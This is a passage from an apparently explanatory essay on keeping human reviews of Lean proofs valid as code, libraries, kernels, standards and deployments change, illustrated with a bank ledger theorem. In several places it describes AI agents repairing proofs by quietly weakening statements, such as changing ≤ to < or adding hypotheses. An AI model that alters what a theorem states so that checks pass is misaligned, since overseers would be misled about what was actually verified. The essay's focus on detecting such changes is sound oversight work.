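| An agent replaces `≤` with `<` in `Covered` | Repository, statement | Human review and machine verdict | Neither |
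| An agent renames `total` to `sumOfBalances` | Repository | Machine verdict | The repository rule discards a sound review |
| The project upgrades Mathlib | Repository, lock file and often toolchain | Machine verdict, and the human review if a definition it relied on has changed | Both rules, if no such definition has changed |
| The bank adds a fee to its Rust program but not to the Lean model | None in the Lean project | Human review now, and the machine verdict once the model includes the fee | Both rules keep a stale review |
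| Somebody publishes a kernel bug | None | Machine verdict | Both rules keep an unreliable verdict |

The changes to `setBalance` and `Covered` don't alter the text of `transfer_total`, and the theorem remains true after each. Someone who compared only the theorem's text would treat the review as still valid both times. But with `<` in `Covered`, the theorem no longer applies when a customer sends their whole balance.

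Renaming `total` doesn't change what the theorem means, but comparator will reject the project until somebody updates the owner's challenge file, which still uses the old name. A new name can also mislead later readers. If an agent renamed `total` to `profit`, a manager might think the theorem was about the bank's earnings. A tool should therefore report renamed definitions even when it keeps the review.

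The finer rule is too cautious when the company upgrades Mathlib, because the lock file always changes. The company can fix this by extending the calculation into the libraries and hashing the definitions that the review set reaches there, such as `Function.update`. If the digest is the same before and after the upgrade, the company can keep the owner's review. A program can hash these definitions even if there are far too many for a person to read. The owner still has to trust the original library definitions, but not every later version of them.

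This extension raises false alarms of its own, for instance when Mathlib's developers rewrite a definition without changing its meaning. But it gives a person a short list of changed definitions to examine, which is much better than knowing only that some part of Mathlib has changed.

The fee is a more serious change because the digests don't reveal it. Suppose the sender has 10, the receiver has 3, and the sender transfers 5 with a fee of 1. The balances become 4 and 8, so the total falls from 13 to 12 unless the fee goes to another account in the ledger. Lean's result about the model is still correct, but the bank no longer runs the program that the model describes. If the Rust code were in the same repository, the repository rule would catch the change, but the finer rule would miss it.

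The owner's approval of the theorem therefore needs a separate record that someone has judged the Lean model to match the Rust program. That record should include digests of both and become stale when either changes. A better solution is to generate the model from the deployed code, as Microsoft does for SymCrypt, because the fee would then appear in the definitions that the theorem uses.

A kernel bug, such as Lean's in July 2026, makes the machine verdict doubtful but doesn't change what the theorem means. A digest can identify the kernel version but can't show that someone has since found a fault in it, so the bank has to follow the security notices for its tools. Each machine verdict should list the checkers that produced it, so that a program can find every verdict that depends on the faulty version.

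In Mozilla's cargo-vet, an auditor can add a "violation" entry for a range of package versions, and cargo-vet then rejects those versions even if the project had exempted them from auditing. A similar entry for a faulty Lean kernel could withdraw every verdict that relied on that kernel alone.

When the bank installs the repaired kernel, the toolchain digest changes, so the finer rule requires another human review. This is usually unnecessary after a kernel fix. The extended digest can again help confirm that the definitions are the same.

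### When an agent repairs a proof

How much reading the finer rule saves depends on how often AI agents alter statements while repairing proofs. Suppose agents repair 1,000 proofs in a month and change the meaning of a reviewed statement in 20 cases. The repository rule would send all 1,000 repairs back for review, and reviewers would have to find the 20 among them. The finer rule would send back those 20, along with any harmless changes that also affected the statement digest.

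Gyevnár and DeDeo found that human authors often changed the signatures of unfinished declarations. That frequency can't be used as the rate at which agents alter statements during repairs, because it covers changes people made for any reason.

A project can measure how often its own repairs change statements by comparing the statement digests before and after each repair. It should count rejected attempts as well as merged ones, because an agent that often tries to add hypotheses such as `Covered` needs closer supervision even if the checks stop every attempt.

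### Reviews that expire without a code change

A review can also become stale when no file has changed. A new edition of a standard may require something the reviewer never checked. For example, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), as amended that December, the EU's certification scheme uses the 2022 edition of the Common Criteria. ISO/IEC published a new edition of the part on assurance, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), in May 2026.

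A new edition of a standard doesn't make an old evaluation wrong, because the product met the criteria that the evaluator used. The EU scheme allows new certificates under some even older standards until the end of 2027. But a customer who needs the new edition has to find out what has changed before relying on the old evaluation. A review record should therefore name the edition as well as the standard.

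New attacks are harder to deal with because nobody can list them in advance. The Common Criteria treats them separately from product changes. Extending a certificate after a minor change gives no assurance against attacks discovered since the original certification. To get that assurance, the certificate's holder can request a re-assessment, in which a laboratory tests the unchanged product against current attacks.

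CCDB's rules for the result depend on whether the report is public:

| Result | Public report | Private report |
|---|---|---|
| The product still reaches its original level | The certificate's validity is longer | No change |
| The product no longer reaches that level | The certificate's validity stays the same, but the lower level must be public | The certificate is no longer valid |

A product can therefore fail a re-assessment and keep its certificate, as long as buyers can see the lower result. A buyer who checks only that the certificate is valid would miss that result.

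The third cause is a change in how people use the artefact. The ledger's owner accepted `Covered` because the payment page checks the balance first. Suppose the bank then releases a phone app that calls `transfer` directly. The ledger has not changed, but the reason for accepting the hypothesis no longer applies. The Common Criteria handles this case well because it treats the same product in a new operating environment as a changed product.

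Somebody has to watch for such changes, so for each assumption in the review record, the owner can name the event that would make it false and the person who would hear about that event. For `Covered`, the event is someone adding a program that calls `transfer`, and the person could be whoever grants programs access to `transfer`.

A fixed expiry date covers events that nobody thought to watch for. The EU scheme limits certificates to five years unless a national authority approves a longer period. In Japan, according to IPA's *Impact Analysis Report Preparation Guidance*, approval of a minor change doesn't extend the certificate's validity, which makes sense because the approval concerns only what the developer changed. An expiry date is a crude safeguard, though, because a serious attack may appear the day after the review, and most reviews that reach their expiry date will probably still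 be sound.

### Reviewing only the difference

When a review does become stale, the reviewer can often reuse much of it. For a Lean theorem, the following procedure combines the digests with Mozilla's standard for auditing differences and the impact analysis from the Common Criteria:

1. Find the last version that somebody reviewed in full, and confirm its digest.
2. Run the machine checks on the new version.
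3. Compare the two review sets. List the declarations that are new, missing or different, and separately list those whose digests changed only because they use a different declaration.
4. Read the old and new text of each different declaration side by side. Then follow its effects up to the theorem, reading unchanged text where necessary.
5. Try the same examples on both versions, including the ones in the original review record.
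6. Check whether the standard, the threats, the deployed program or the users have changed.
7. Compare the new theorem with the frozen claim.
8. Write a new record that identifies both versions and lists what the reviewer read.

If `setBalance` changes, the reviewer also has to reread `transfer`, because its behaviour may have changed even though its text has not. The seventh step matters because a theorem can differ only slightly from its previous version and still no longer match the claim.

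Lean can help with the fourth step. When a hypothesis changes, a tool can ask for a proof that every case the old hypothesis allowed is still allowed:

```lean
theorem still_covered (l : Ledger Account) (sender : Account)
    (amount : Nat) (h : Old.Covered l sender amount) :
    Covered l sender amount
```

If the agent has replaced `≤` with `<`, this is false when the amount equals the sender's balance, so the reviewer learns exactly which case the theorem no longer covers. Asking Lean to derive the old version of `transfer_total` from the new one would be useless, because the old theorem already has a proof and Lean could accept the derivation however weak the new theorem was.

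Reviewing the difference isn't always worthwhile. The ledger's review set has only seven short declarations, and the owner could read them all in less time than it takes to compare two versions carefully. Reviewing the difference is more useful for a theorem like the one in the Carleson project with 105 declarations left to read, particularly if only two or three have changed.

### How small differences add up

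Reviewers can reasonably approve each change and still end up with a result that nobody would have approved as a whole. Suppose agents add conditions to `Covered` over several months. The first change excludes transfers of a whole balance, the next excludes transfers between a customer's own accounts, and another excludes payments above a daily limit. Each reviewer compares the new version only with the previous one and sees a single sensible condition.

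If each change excludes 5% of the transfers that the theorem still covered, then after ten changes it covers:

```text
0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60
```

The theorem now leaves out about 40% of the transfers it originally covered, though no reviewer accepted a loss of more than 5%. A comparison with the original version would show the whole loss at once.

Mistakes accumulate too. If a reviewer has a 2% chance of accepting a harmful fault in each difference, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one such fault after 50 differences is:

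```text
1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64
```

A later reviewer who reads only the next diff is unlikely to find the earlier fault, because it is now in the text they assume is correct.

The starting point may not have been reviewed either. When a project adopts cargo-vet, the tool automatically exempts the project's existing packages so that developers don't have to audit them all first. Auditors can then review differences from an exempted version. Mozilla points out that this still protects against future attacks, which is a good reason to do it. But after a year of such reviews, the original code may still be unaudited, even though every change to it has been audited. Someone who sees a long list of approved differences could easily conclude that the whole package has been audited.

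The Common Criteria deals with part of this problem by measuring changes against the certified version. Several minor changes can together count as a major one, which requires a new evaluation. The CCDB gives no formula for when they do and leaves that decision to the authority.

A Lean project can make this decision less arbitrary by recording which version somebody last read in full. It can then count how many reviews since that reading have covered only the changes, and how many declarations in the review set have changed. The owner should set limits on both counts before the changes begin, because somebody under pressure to release the next version can always argue that it differs only slightly from the last one. Any change to a hypothesis of the main theorem should require a full reading, whatever the counts.
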